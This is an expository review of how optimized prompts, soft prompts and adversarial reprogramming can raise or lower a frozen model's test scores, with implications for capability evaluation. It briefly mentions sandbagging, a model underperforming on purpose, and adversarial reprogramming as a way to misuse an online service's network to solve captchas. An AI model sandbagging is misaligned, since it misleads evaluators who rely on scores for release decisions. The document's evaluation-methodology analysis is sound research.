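# Inputs Optimized to Make Any Model Look Competent, and What They Mean for Capability Evaluation

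## Background: models, prompts and test scores

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Evaluators ask the model questions, compare its answers with the correct ones, and report the share it got right. AI companies and governments rely on these scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Someone usually adds instructions and examples to each question, and a computer program can keep adjusting this text until the score rises, without changing the model.

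### Weights and inputs

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. It uses two kinds of numbers, the weights and the input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next. A large language model has billions of them. The input is whatever the network is processing, such as the pixels of a photograph or a passage of text. For text, software first splits the passage into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The network then uses the sequence of embeddings to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

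Training usually works by gradient descent. A program measures the error of the network's output on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. The program can also hold the weights fixed and use the same calculation to find how each number in the input should change to reduce the error. A frozen model is a network whose weights stay fixed during both the search for an input and the test. An untrained model is a network whose weights are still at their random starting values. A prompt is whatever comes before or around a test question in the input, including instructions and worked examples.

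### Encode, run, decode

To test a frozen model, an evaluator encodes the question as an input that the network accepts, runs the network, and decodes the output into an answer. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) writes this as h_g(f(h_f(x))), where h_f encodes the question x, f is the frozen network and h_g decodes the output. The paper studies adversarial reprogramming, which makes a frozen network do a new task by adding one fixed, optimized pattern to every input. One experiment used this method to make image classifiers count squares. The classifiers' labels were names of animals and objects, so the decoding step arbitrarily mapped one label to "one square", another to "two squares", and so on.

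The scheme also fits language models. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The encode step put a few extra words and a blank after each review, and BERT gave every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The decode step compared the total probability of a set of words that stood for "favourable" with the total for a set that stood for "unfavourable". One favourable set contained "marvelous", "philanthrop" and "Cris". The researchers got these words from a classifier they had fitted to labelled reviews, rather than choosing them by hand, so even the decode step carried information about the task.

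Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, define a test score as an average over the n test questions. With the decode step written out, their formula becomes

S = (1/n) · Σ J(yᵢ, D(M(E(xᵢ))))

where E encodes question xᵢ, M is the model, D decodes, and J compares the result with the correct answer yᵢ, for instance giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model is only one part of the formula, and a change to E or D can move S just as a change to M can. The score therefore belongs to encoding, running and decoding together. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, make the same point about published research: a capability claim that leaves out how the testers ran the model is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Such omissions are common. In their audit, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the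 reasoning mode was on or off.

### Kinds of optimized input

*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt optimization as a search for the prompt with the highest average score on a set of questions with known answers. Methods differ mainly in how large a set of prompts they search.

In a narrow search, an evaluator picks from a short list of prompts, most of them written by people or paraphrased from what people wrote. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested factual recall with at most 16 candidate prompts for each type of fact, such as birthplaces. The best prompt, picked using many labelled questions, scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher on average than prompts picked using only five. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how much language models achieve from a handful of examples,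 because researchers had used many more examples to choose the prompt.

A language model can also write the candidate prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the current prompt on a small batch of questions, then gives a language model the prompt, transcripts, scores and any error messages, and has it propose a revision. Revisions that do better on the batch join a pool. The next round starts from a candidate that holds the top score on at least one question, because a search that always revises the overall leader tends to get stuck. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the method raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 49.33% to 59.33%, a gain of about three problems. The finished prompts are readable and often long. One, for a two-stage document search, lists lessons drawn from the training questions about what the first stage tends to miss.

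Few-shot examples are solved examples placed in the prompt before the question. Here the search is over which examples to include and in what order (five examples allow 120 orders). Researchers disagree about whether examples or instructions matter more. *CAPO* (2025) notes that simple random selection of examples can outperform sophisticated optimization of the instructions. But Agrawal and colleagues found that their rewritten instructions alone beat a leading method that optimizes instructions and examples together, which they attribute partly to newer models following instructions better.

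A token search doesn't require the prompt to make sense. Shin and colleagues began with three to six blank positions, the same for every review. At each step, they used the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the probability of the correct labels if placed in a given position. The program then tried the 10 or 100 most promising tokens and kept the best. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, six positions allow about 7 × 10²⁶ prompts. The prompt found for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, included the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". BERT's accuracy on the test reviews was 63.2% with a sensible hand-written prompt and 82.3% with an optimized one.

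Soft prompts also remove the restriction to the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt consists of freely adjustable vectors, usually found by gradient descent, that take the place of token embeddings. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) froze an entire language model and updated only these vectors. In its largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long has 20,480 adjustable numbers. With longer soft prompts, a model of that size matched the results of retraining all its weights for the task. Most of the vectors don't correspond to readable text. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a result about what soft prompts can do in untrained models.

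### What access each kind needs

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as input embeddings or output token probabilities. White-box access adds gradients, internal activations and the ability to retrain the model.

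| What the search varies | Example | Access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list of prompts | Perez and colleagues | Black-box, or grey-box if the choice uses token probabilities |
| Instructions rewritten by a language model | Agrawal and colleagues | Black-box |
| Selection and order of few-shot examples | *CAPO* | Black-box |
| Tokens, guided by gradients | Shin and colleagues | White-box |
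| Soft prompt vectors, by gradient descent | Lester and colleagues | White-box |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, so they can use only methods that produce ordinary text. Text optimized on one model can also work on another, which loosens this restriction a little. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on the small open model Qwen3 8B, and the same prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks by 9 points. Soft prompts cannot be entered into another company's chat window. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, counts this as an advantage, because a soft prompt that brings out a dangerous ability is of little use to an attacker without access to the model's internals.

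### Test questions, chance and controls

The questions used to optimize a prompt form the development set. A held-out test consists of questions that played no part in finding or choosing the prompt, and only a score on those shows whether the prompt works on new questions. Perez and colleagues add that the development set counts as data the method has used, because a developer could have trained on those labelled examples instead.

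A score should also be compared with the chance level, which is what guessing would achieve, or 25% on a test with four equally likely options. When some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common one can do better than random guessing. In one test by Shin and colleagues, BERT had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. "Neither" was correct 56.7% of the time, so BERT's 62.3% with an optimized prompt was only 5.6 points better than always answering "neither". BERT's 55.4% on a balanced version of the test is better evidence of ability, because a fixed answer would score only 33.3%.

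A control is a comparison run that removes the supposed source of the ability. To test the claim that training gave BERT its ability to understand film reviews, an evaluator can repeat the whole procedure, including prompt optimization, on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy might also pass, since some untrained networks pass simple tests once their input has been optimized.

### The answer key and the bad prompt

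If a prompt contains the answer key to a 100-question multiple-choice exam with four options per question, a model that can only find a question's number in the prompt and copy the letter beside it will score 100%. Without the key, it will score about 25% by guessing. Copying is a real but modest ability. Nordby found that a soft prompt of four vectors was enough to make a language model with only 70 million weights repeat a single token almost without error.

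A held-out test exposes this prompt because the key has no entries for new questions. It would not expose a prompt that contains a method, such as a table of conversion factors. With that table, a model that can multiply can convert between units that never appeared in its training, and the table works as well on new questions as on old ones. Such a prompt teaches the model, because it supplies information about the task that the weights lacked. Eliciting an ability means bringing out something the weights already support. Good performance on held-out questions can result from either.

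Answer keys also turn up in real evaluations. Some models search the web while they answer, and the search sometimes returns a page with both the test question and its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as the most serious of three grades of leakage, since the model can just look up the answer. In the milder grades, the search returns only the question's wording, or links that contain the benchmark's name. Hiding the questions from the prompt's author doesn't prevent this, because the model finds the answer during the test.

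A bad prompt can cause the opposite error. Agrawal and colleagues ran their optimizer in reverse, looking for instructions that would lower the score while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt scattered trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins among the instructions, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, and a decode step that reads only that part will mark them wrong even if the working above is correct. The weights were identical in both runs, so anyone who saw only the 10% would have badly underestimated the model's mathematical ability. Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, can produce the same kind of low score.

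Shin and colleagues argue that prompting gives a lower bound on what a model "knows", and Nordby similarly warns that failure under one prompt does not show that the model lacks an ability. This seems right about failures, but a success establishes a lower bound only if the prompt did not supply the answers or the method, and the answer-key case shows that a prompt can supply the answers.

Current practice makes it hard to tell how much of a test score reflects the model's own ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build prompts, code and format checks around a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. On four tests of reasoning about what people believe and want, its average accuracy was 0.488 with a plain prompt and 0.912 in the best run. Overfitting to the development set explains little of the gain, since the best score there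 exceeded the final score by only 0.021 on average. All 57 systems built for this model enforced the answer format, which may have recovered answers the model could already give, but 31 also contained code that worked out some answers by fixed rules. On BigToM, where the answer often depends on whether a character saw something change, the systems built by GPT-5.5 averaged 1.000, up from 0.503, and the best of them had turned the test into rules. On MuMA-ToM, where builders mostly left the reasoning to the model, GPT-5.5's systems raised accuracy from 0.469 to 0.857.

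## Reprogramming image networks through their input

Elsayed and colleagues introduced adversarial reprogramming in 2018 as an attack on image classifiers. Earlier attacks altered a picture so that a network would mislabel it. With reprogramming, the attacker gets useful answers to a new task without knowing them in advance, because the frozen network computes them. One worry was theft, since a spammer could use an online photo service's network to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. The experiments also matter for capability evaluation, because they made networks pass tests they had not been trained for.

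### Making the program

The six networks in the study could already sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. One of the new tasks was MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The procedure for MNIST had four steps:

1. Place a digit, 28 by 28 pixels, at the centre of an image of 299 by 299 pixels.
2. Fill the surrounding frame with adjustable colours. This frame is the program, and it is the same for every digit. It contains 265,851 adjustable numbers.
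3. Let the first ten ImageNet categories stand for the ten digits, so that "tench" (a fish) means 0, "goldfish" means 1, and so on up to "ostrich" for 9.
4. Run the network on a batch of labelled training digits, measure how much probability it gives to the right categories, and use gradient descent to adjust the frame. Repeat tens of thousands of times.

In symbols, the program P, the combined image X and the loss L (the quantity that gradient descent reduces) are

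P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X = X̃ + P

L = −log p(h(y) | X) + λ‖W‖²

W holds the adjustable numbers. M is a mask with 0 where the digit is and 1 in the frame, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, the pixel range. X̃ is the large image with only the digit in it. h(y) is the category that stands for the correct digit y, and p is the probability the network assigns to it. The first term of the loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The second term penalizes large entries in W to reduce overfitting.

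Elsayed and colleagues fixed this arbitrary label map before the search, so only the frame could steer each digit towards the right category.

### Why the network must be nonlinear

A linear model multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the input consists of an image x and a program θ, the output is

v₁ · x + v₂ · θ

where v₁ and v₂ are the weights on the two parts. The second term is the same for every image. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a program can therefore push a linear model towards one answer or another, but cannot change how the model processes the image. If image A scores 3 and image B scores 1, no program will make B score higher than A.

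Neural networks apply a nonlinear function between their linear steps, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a small network computes ReLU(x + p₁) − 2·ReLU(x + p₂), where x lies between 0 and 5 and the program sets p₁ and p₂. With p₁ = 0 and p₂ = −10, the second part is always zero and the output is x. With p₁ = −10 and p₂ = 0, the first part is always zero and the output is −2x. The program can therefore reverse the order of the images just by adding different constants, because the constants determine which parts of the network produce nonzero values.

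### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues tried three tasks: counting squares, classifying MNIST digits, and classifying CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten categories. The counting task used computer-drawn images with one to ten white squares on a grid of 16 positions. The researchers also tried a variant of the MNIST task, with the pixels scrambled to remove any resemblance to photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100,000 generated images for counting and on test images for the other tasks. Guessing would score about 10%.

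| Network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Scrambled MNIST | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 | 97.09 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 | 97.15 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 | 96.83 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 | 96.91 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 | 96.78 | 17.56 |
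| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 | 97.17 | 93.25 |

Inception V3 scored 97.81% on the training digits and 97.53% on the test digits, so the frames did not simply memorize the training set. Four of the six networks did better on scrambled digits than on ordinary ones, which is evidence against the idea that reprogramming works because digits look a little like the photographs in ImageNet. A version of Inception V3 with extra training to resist altered images was no harder to reprogram and scored 97.52%.

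The last column is a control, in which Elsayed and colleagues repeated the MNIST search on networks with random weights. Five of the six networks scored between 10% and 45%. Two of these scores are no better than giving the same answer for every image. The MNIST test set has 1,135 ones and 1,032 twos among its 10,000 digits, so always answering "1" scores 11.35% and always answering "2" scores 10.32%.

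Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task is important for reprogramming. The result surprised them, because random networks have a rich structure that a program might exploit. They suggested that the random weights might be badly scaled, but they could not tell whether no good program existed for these networks or the search had failed to find one. The untrained ResNet V2 50 scored 93.25%, which shows that a network can score high on this task without training and gives a reason to suspect that the search was at fault.

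### Batch normalization and the untrained networks

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, traced much of the failure to a software default. The networks in these experiments contain batch normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a usable range. During training, each of these layers records the mean and variance of its inputs, and afterwards it uses these records to shift and rescale the inputs it receives. An untrained network has no records, so the software uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which leaves the numbers unchanged. In a network with dozens of layers, the numbers can then grow or shrink at every step until the output is of little use.

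To fix this, Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network and let the normalization layers record what they received. They then froze each network, including these records. The noise contained no digits, so this step could not have taught the networks anything about the task.

They combined digits and programs in two ways. The first was the 2018 frame, with the digit scaled to a chosen fraction r of the image's width. The second enlarged the digit to fill the image and blended it with the program, as v·(digit) + (1 − v)·(program). At v ≈ 0.046, the digit is only faintly visible. For each setting, they averaged the test accuracy of five networks with fresh random weights. The table compares their results, in percent, with the 2018 results for untrained networks on MNIST.

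| Untrained network | Elsayed and colleagues, frame | Englert and Lazić, frame, r ≈ 0.10 | Englert and Lazić, blend, v ≈ 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |
| ResNet 50 | – | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | 88.5 | 91.8 |

In the 2018 images, the digit was 28 pixels wide in a 299-pixel-wide image, a ratio of 0.094, so the two frame columns are roughly comparable. Three of the four networks in both columns did far better with the new normalization records, and blending improved the results of all six networks further. The comparison does not exactly isolate the effect of batch normalization, because the two teams also used different software and search settings. Those differences may explain why ResNet V2 50 did worse with the frame in 2022 than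 in 2018.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the digit and program were combined. At v ≈ 0.001, with the digit almost invisible, all six networks scored between 10% and 13%. At v ≈ 0.46, the untrained EfficientNet-B0 averaged 95.1%, about the same as the weakest trained networks of 2018. The range of 72% to 92% at v ≈ 0.046 does not depend much on the exact choice of v, since less than half that value still gave 69% to 90%.

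Chance differences in the random weights and the search affected some networks more than others. ResNet V2 152 averaged 33.6% with the frame, with a standard deviation of 25.9 points across five runs. Englert and Lazić explain that where the spread is this large, some runs produced a working program and the others produced nothing useful.

An evaluator who compared the trained Inception V3's 97.5% with the untrained network's 45.4% would have credited training with 52 points. The difference is only about 7 points when the comparison uses the 90.2% that an untrained network reached in 2022. Neither untrained network contained any knowledge of digits, so the improvement between them came entirely from scaling, the way of combining the images, and the search. An untrained network's failure is therefore weak evidence that training supplied the ability. Before drawing that conclusion, the evaluator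 should check that the numbers inside the untrained network stay in a usable range, tune the search for that network separately, and repeat it with several sets of random weights. The same care applies to untrained language models.

MNIST is also an easy test, since a linear classifier trained directly on its pixels gets about 92% right. At v ≈ 0.046, the untrained networks scored lower on two harder datasets of the same size, with 70% to 77% on photographs of clothing and 43% to 76% on handwritten Japanese characters. Englert and Lazić left more difficult tasks to later work, so their results do not show that a reprogrammed network with random weights can do everything a reprogrammed trained network can.

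### A proof for random weights

Englert and Lazić also proved that, for a simple kind of network and task, a good program exists even when the weights are random. The network has two layers and computes

N(x) = Σ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x)

The network has width k and input dimension d. Each of its k neurons multiplies the d input numbers by its own random weights wⱼ, applies ReLU, and adds the result to the output N(x) with a random sign aⱼ. The sign of N(x) is the network's answer.

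The task is to tell a black-and-white pattern φ from its negative, with black and white swapped. Noise flips each pixel independently with probability ½ − τ, so a small τ makes the task hard.

By chance, about half of the neurons are helpful. A helpful neuron either responds to φ and raises the output, or responds to the negative and lowers it. The other neurons do the opposite and hurt. The program is an input pattern p that leaves the helpful neurons alone and switches off the harmful ones:

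wⱼ · p = 0 for each helpful neuron

wⱼ · p = −√(d/m) for each harmful neuron, where m is the number of harmful neurons

Adding p to an image lowers the input to every harmful neuron, and ReLU turns negative inputs into zero. The helpful neurons behave as before, and their combined output roughly measures how closely the image matches φ.

These requirements form k equations with d unknowns, one for each entry of p. When k is at most d, random weights almost certainly make the equations independent, so a solution exists. This is why the theorem requires that the width not exceed the input dimension. With more neurons than inputs, the equations would generally have no exact solution, though a wider network might still be reprogrammable in some other way.

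The proof needs two more conditions. The image must be too weak to overcome the negative push, so its length must grow more slowly than d/√k. There must also be enough neurons to average out the noise, so 1/τ must grow more slowly than √k. Under these conditions, the expected accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100% for large enough d.

The program depends on φ, but the random weights contain no information about it. The network provides many random detectors, and the program selects the ones that suit the task. In this case the program supplies the ability to do the task instead of eliciting one the network already had. The theorem shows that such a program exists, but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

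### How training can make reprogramming fail

Training can reduce these detectors to just two. Englert and Lazić considered the same kind of network after unlimited training on two easily separated classes. Any two training examples from the same class have a positive inner product, and any two from different classes have an inner product of zero or less. They proved that every neuron either drops out or becomes a scaled copy of one of two detectors, v₊ for the first class and v₋ for the second.

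A program can now only shift the responses of two detectors. Suppose that the new task's pattern φ points against the difference v₊ − v₋. If the program favours one detector, the network gets one class wrong almost every time, and if it favours the other, the other class suffers. For any program,

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ² cos² α)

where α is the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋. With 784 pixels, a 40% chance of flipping each one, and a cosine of −0.5, no program can exceed 51%.

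The bound is weak for unrelated tasks. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/28 in size, and the bound then allows 99%. The bound also assumes a label map fixed in advance. If an evaluator can swap the two labels after seeing the task, they can make the cosine positive, and the bound no longer applies. So the theorem shows that training can block reprogramming for tasks opposed to the original one, but not that training generally does so. Englert and Lazić did not test the effect experimentally.

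### When reprogramming succeeds

Some trained networks resist reprogramming in practice. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. AlexNet, an older image network, reached 90.1% when it was trained on ImageNet and then reprogrammed to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. When it was trained only on handwritten Chinese digits, it reached 21.8%, hardly better than the 20.5% Zheng and colleagues got with random weights. A small network trained on the Chinese digits reached 19.1%. Similarity between the old and new tasks evidently didn't help. Zheng and colleagues suggest that even a large network computes a simple function after training on a small, simple dataset, which limits what a program can make it do.

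Zheng and colleagues explain the success of reprogramming by how well the gradients of the training images align. Each image's gradient shows how the frame should change to reduce the error on that image. All images share one frame, so the search follows the average gradient, and the individual gradients cancel out where they disagree. Zheng and colleagues measured alignment as the size of the average gradient divided by the average size of the individual gradients. Alignment measured after the search had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

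Englert and Lazić object that this is unsurprising and useless for prediction, because alignment before the search did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Their objection seems right, since the two networks trained on Chinese digits started with the highest alignment, about 92%, and still failed.

In *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) link the success of reprogramming to the quality of the original network. They approximate networks with kernel methods, which make predictions from a similarity score for each pair of inputs. The scores for all pairs of training examples in the new task form a matrix. If its smallest eigenvalue is large, the network distinguishes the examples well and the reprogrammed network can fit them closely. Under their assumptions, this eigenvalue rises with the corresponding one for the original task, so a network that fits its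 original task well should also be easier to reprogram. In two of the three network families they tested, errors on the original and new tasks both fell as networks got deeper. The third family did not follow this pattern, which they attribute to a failed assumption.

In the same experiments, accuracy depended strongly on the form of the input change. Chung and colleagues trained networks on ten ImageNet categories and reprogrammed them for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 7% to 16%, about what guessing would give, with a frame of 1,344 adjustable numbers, and 38% to 48% with a learned layer that transformed the whole image before it entered the network. An evaluator who tried only the frame would have concluded that these networks could not be reprogrammed for CIFAR-10. However, the learned layer has about 5.3 million weights and may do some of the classifying itself, so the frozen network may not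 account for all of the higher accuracy.

The rule that turns the network's outputs into answers can matter as much as optimizing the program. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) compared two such rules on the same frozen ResNet-18 with the same form of program. The better rule, applied to the network's initial outputs, beat the weaker rule with long optimization of the program.

Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, distinguish two causes of failure that more training examples cannot fix. The frozen network may give the same label to images that need different answers, so no label map can tell them apart. Or its labels may contain the needed information, but the permitted label maps cannot use it.

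One demonstration used classifiers trained on upright MNIST digits for a new task, which was to classify digits turned by 90 degrees as odd or even. The input could be rotated in one of four ways, and a label map assigned each of the ten digit labels to "odd" or "even". With both the rotation and the label map, one of the classifiers made errors on 0.98% of test images. Without the rotation, its error rate was 39.8%, because it misclassified the sideways digits. With the rotation but a label map that could only split the digits at a single cutoff between low and high, the error rate was 36.1%, because odd and even digits alternate.

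Ye and colleagues also proved that the number of labelled examples needed to find a good combination of input change and label map grows with the sum of their flexibilities. In an artificial task, they could place up to eight yes-or-no choices in either part, and the errors were the same either way, so the label map could carry as much information about that task as the input change.

Their untrained control scored near chance, with error rates of 43.6% and 50.8% for the two network types. They take this as confirmation that reprogramming helps only when the frozen network already separates the relevant structure. But four rotations and 1,024 label maps allow only 4,096 combinations, whereas most of Englert and Lazić's programs had 150,528 adjustable numbers. The control shows that this small set of choices could not have solved the task without a trained network, but not that an untrained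 network would fail with a more flexible program.

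## What a prompt can make an untrained transformer compute

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also do some tasks without training. Hsu and Lai proved that a very simple transformer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class, given the right soft prompt. Their proof includes a formula for the prompt, so we can separate what the prompt supplies from what the frozen network does.

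### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, such as the embeddings of the tokens in a sentence. Attention is the operation that moves information between them. The network multiplies each vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update one vector, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position j and divides by a constant. The result is a score sⱼ. The output is

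Σ exp(sⱼ) · vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where vⱼ is the value at position j. This is a weighted average of the values, in which positions with higher scores count for more. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, the output is about 0.88.

Hsu and Lai's network has one attention layer and leaves out most other parts of a real transformer. The question is a single vector x, such as the coordinates of a point, and the correct answer is a number f(x). The prompt consists of n vectors p₁, …, pₙ that come before x. The score of a prompt vector is then

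sᵢ = x · (A pᵢ) + b · pᵢ

and the number it contributes to the average is c · pᵢ. The matrix A and the vectors b and c depend only on the frozen weights. By choosing pᵢ, the author of the prompt controls what that vector contributes and how much weight it gets for each question.

### Solving for the prompt

The Nadaraya-Watson kernel estimator, a statistical method from 1964, is also a weighted average. It predicts the answer to x from labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) by averaging their labels, with more weight on examples close to x:

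K(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) · yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a small h, the nearest example decides almost everything.

The squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² equals ‖x‖² − 2x · xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖². The ‖x‖² part is the same for every example, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The remaining exponent, x · xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h², is linear in x, just like an attention score. Attention therefore reproduces the kernel estimator if each prompt vector satisfies

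A pᵢ = xᵢ / h²

b · pᵢ = −‖xᵢ‖² / 2h² + β

c · pᵢ = yᵢ

The equations with A and b give the example the right weight for every possible question, and the equation with c inserts its label. The question also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Raising the score of every prompt vector by a constant β multiplies its weight by exp(β), so β = 10 makes the unwanted term about 22,000 times smaller relative to the prompt's terms.

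Each prompt vector thus encodes one labelled example, and the whole prompt is a training set. The encoding is specific to the network, so another random network would need different vectors for the same examples.

If x has d entries, each prompt vector must satisfy d + 2 equations, using as many adjustable numbers as the network is wide. A solution exists for every possible example if the network is wide enough and none of the d + 2 rows of coefficients is a linear combination of the others. Hsu and Lai call this the rank condition. Random Gaussian weights meet it with probability 1, because a violation would require an exact coincidence, like a random point landing exactly on a given plane. Each vector has its own system of equations, so adding examples never makes the existing systems harder to solve. In the proof for image networks, by contrast, a single program had to satisfy one equation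 per neuron.

Hsu and Lai first prove their result with fixed steps for turning x into the network's input and for reading out the answer. They then prove the same result for a network in which these steps also have random weights.

### Learning odd and even from four examples

Suppose the task is to label even numbers 0 and odd numbers 1. The prompt has four vectors, which encode the examples 0, 1, 2 and 3 with their labels. If the bandwidth is 0.5, the vector for the number 3 must satisfy A p = 12, b · p = β − 18 and c · p = 1. When β is large, the network's output is almost exactly the kernel estimate.

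When the question is 1, the example at 1 has weight 1, those at 0 and 2 have weight exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 each, and the one at 3 has weight 0.0003. The examples at 1 and 3 have label 1, so the estimate is 1.0003 / 1.271 ≈ 0.79. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Question | Estimate | Rounded | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
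| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

An evaluator who tested only the numbers from 0 to 3 would report a perfect score, but the prompt supplies those answers and the network has learned nothing about divisibility. At 4, the nearest example is 3, so the network copies the label of 3 and is wrong. It gives every larger number the same label, which is right half the time. It also fails to interpolate, since without the vector for 2, its estimate at 2 would be 1.00, because 1 and 3 are both odd.

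The same network can do well on new questions when similar questions have similar answers. For example, if the task is "greater than 1" and the prompt labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 0, 1 and 1, the estimates round to the correct label for all four examples and for every whole number above 3. This success comes from the examples in the prompt and from averaging, so doing well on held-out questions does not show that training gave a network its ability.

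### How the error falls as the prompt grows

Hsu and Lai's theorem covers Hölder functions, which cannot change too abruptly. For some constants L and α, with α between 0 and 1, they satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖^α

With α = 1, this means that the function has a maximum steepness. The examples are at random points, and their labels may contain noise. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to

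n^(−2α / (2α + d))

where n is the number of prompt vectors. Here d is the number of dimensions in which the questions really vary. For points on the surface of a sphere it is 2, even though each point has three coordinates.

For α = 1, halving the error takes 4 times as many prompt vectors when d = 2, 64 times as many when d = 10, and 2,048 times as many when d = 20. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method that learns from n noisy examples can improve on this rate for all functions in the class. The untrained network therefore uses the examples efficiently, but it contains no information about the task that could reduce the number needed.

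### A formula can succeed where gradient descent fails

Hsu and Lai tested their formula on networks of width 256, using the task of predicting a wavy function on a sphere from noisy examples. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The formula's prompts gave almost exactly the same errors as the kernel estimator, whether only the attention weights were random or all the weights were.

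Hsu and Lai also used gradient descent to search for prompts. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts improved slightly faster than the formula's prompts as the number of examples grew, so the formula does not give the best possible prompt. When all the weights were random, gradient descent learned nothing meaningful. They attribute this to a numerical problem, in which the weights produced attention scores too large for gradient descent to handle. The formula did find good prompts for these networks, so an evaluator who relied on gradient descent would have wrongly concluded that none existed. The same could happen with the untrained image networks.

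The prompt gives the network more vectors to compute with, as well as information. Without a prompt, even a network with trained weights had an error of about 1 at every sample size, because attention had only the question itself to average over and the network could compute only a linear function plus a constant. When Hsu and Lai put random, frozen vectors before the question and trained the weights of the first kind of network, it did about as well as with a trained prompt.

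Gradient descent sometimes finds prompts that work on untrained networks. Wang and Lin (2025) report in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* that randomly initialized transformers memorized finite datasets effectively after prompt tuning. Datasets with simpler underlying patterns needed shorter prompts.

Most theorems in this field are less practical than Hsu and Lai's formula. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) points out that such results often prove only that a solution exists and leave open whether training can find it. Even Hsu and Lai's formula requires labelled examples and full access to the weights.

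### Networks built to follow prompts

Earlier proofs that prompting is universal, meaning that a transformer can be prompted to approximate any function in a broad class, relied on specially built weights. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, divided the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, on which only finitely many functions exist. If the input and output are each a single number with ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰ functions. Wang and colleagues constructed a transformer whose weights encode every function on a given grid, so a finer grid requires a different transformer. The prompt selects which function the transformer computes.

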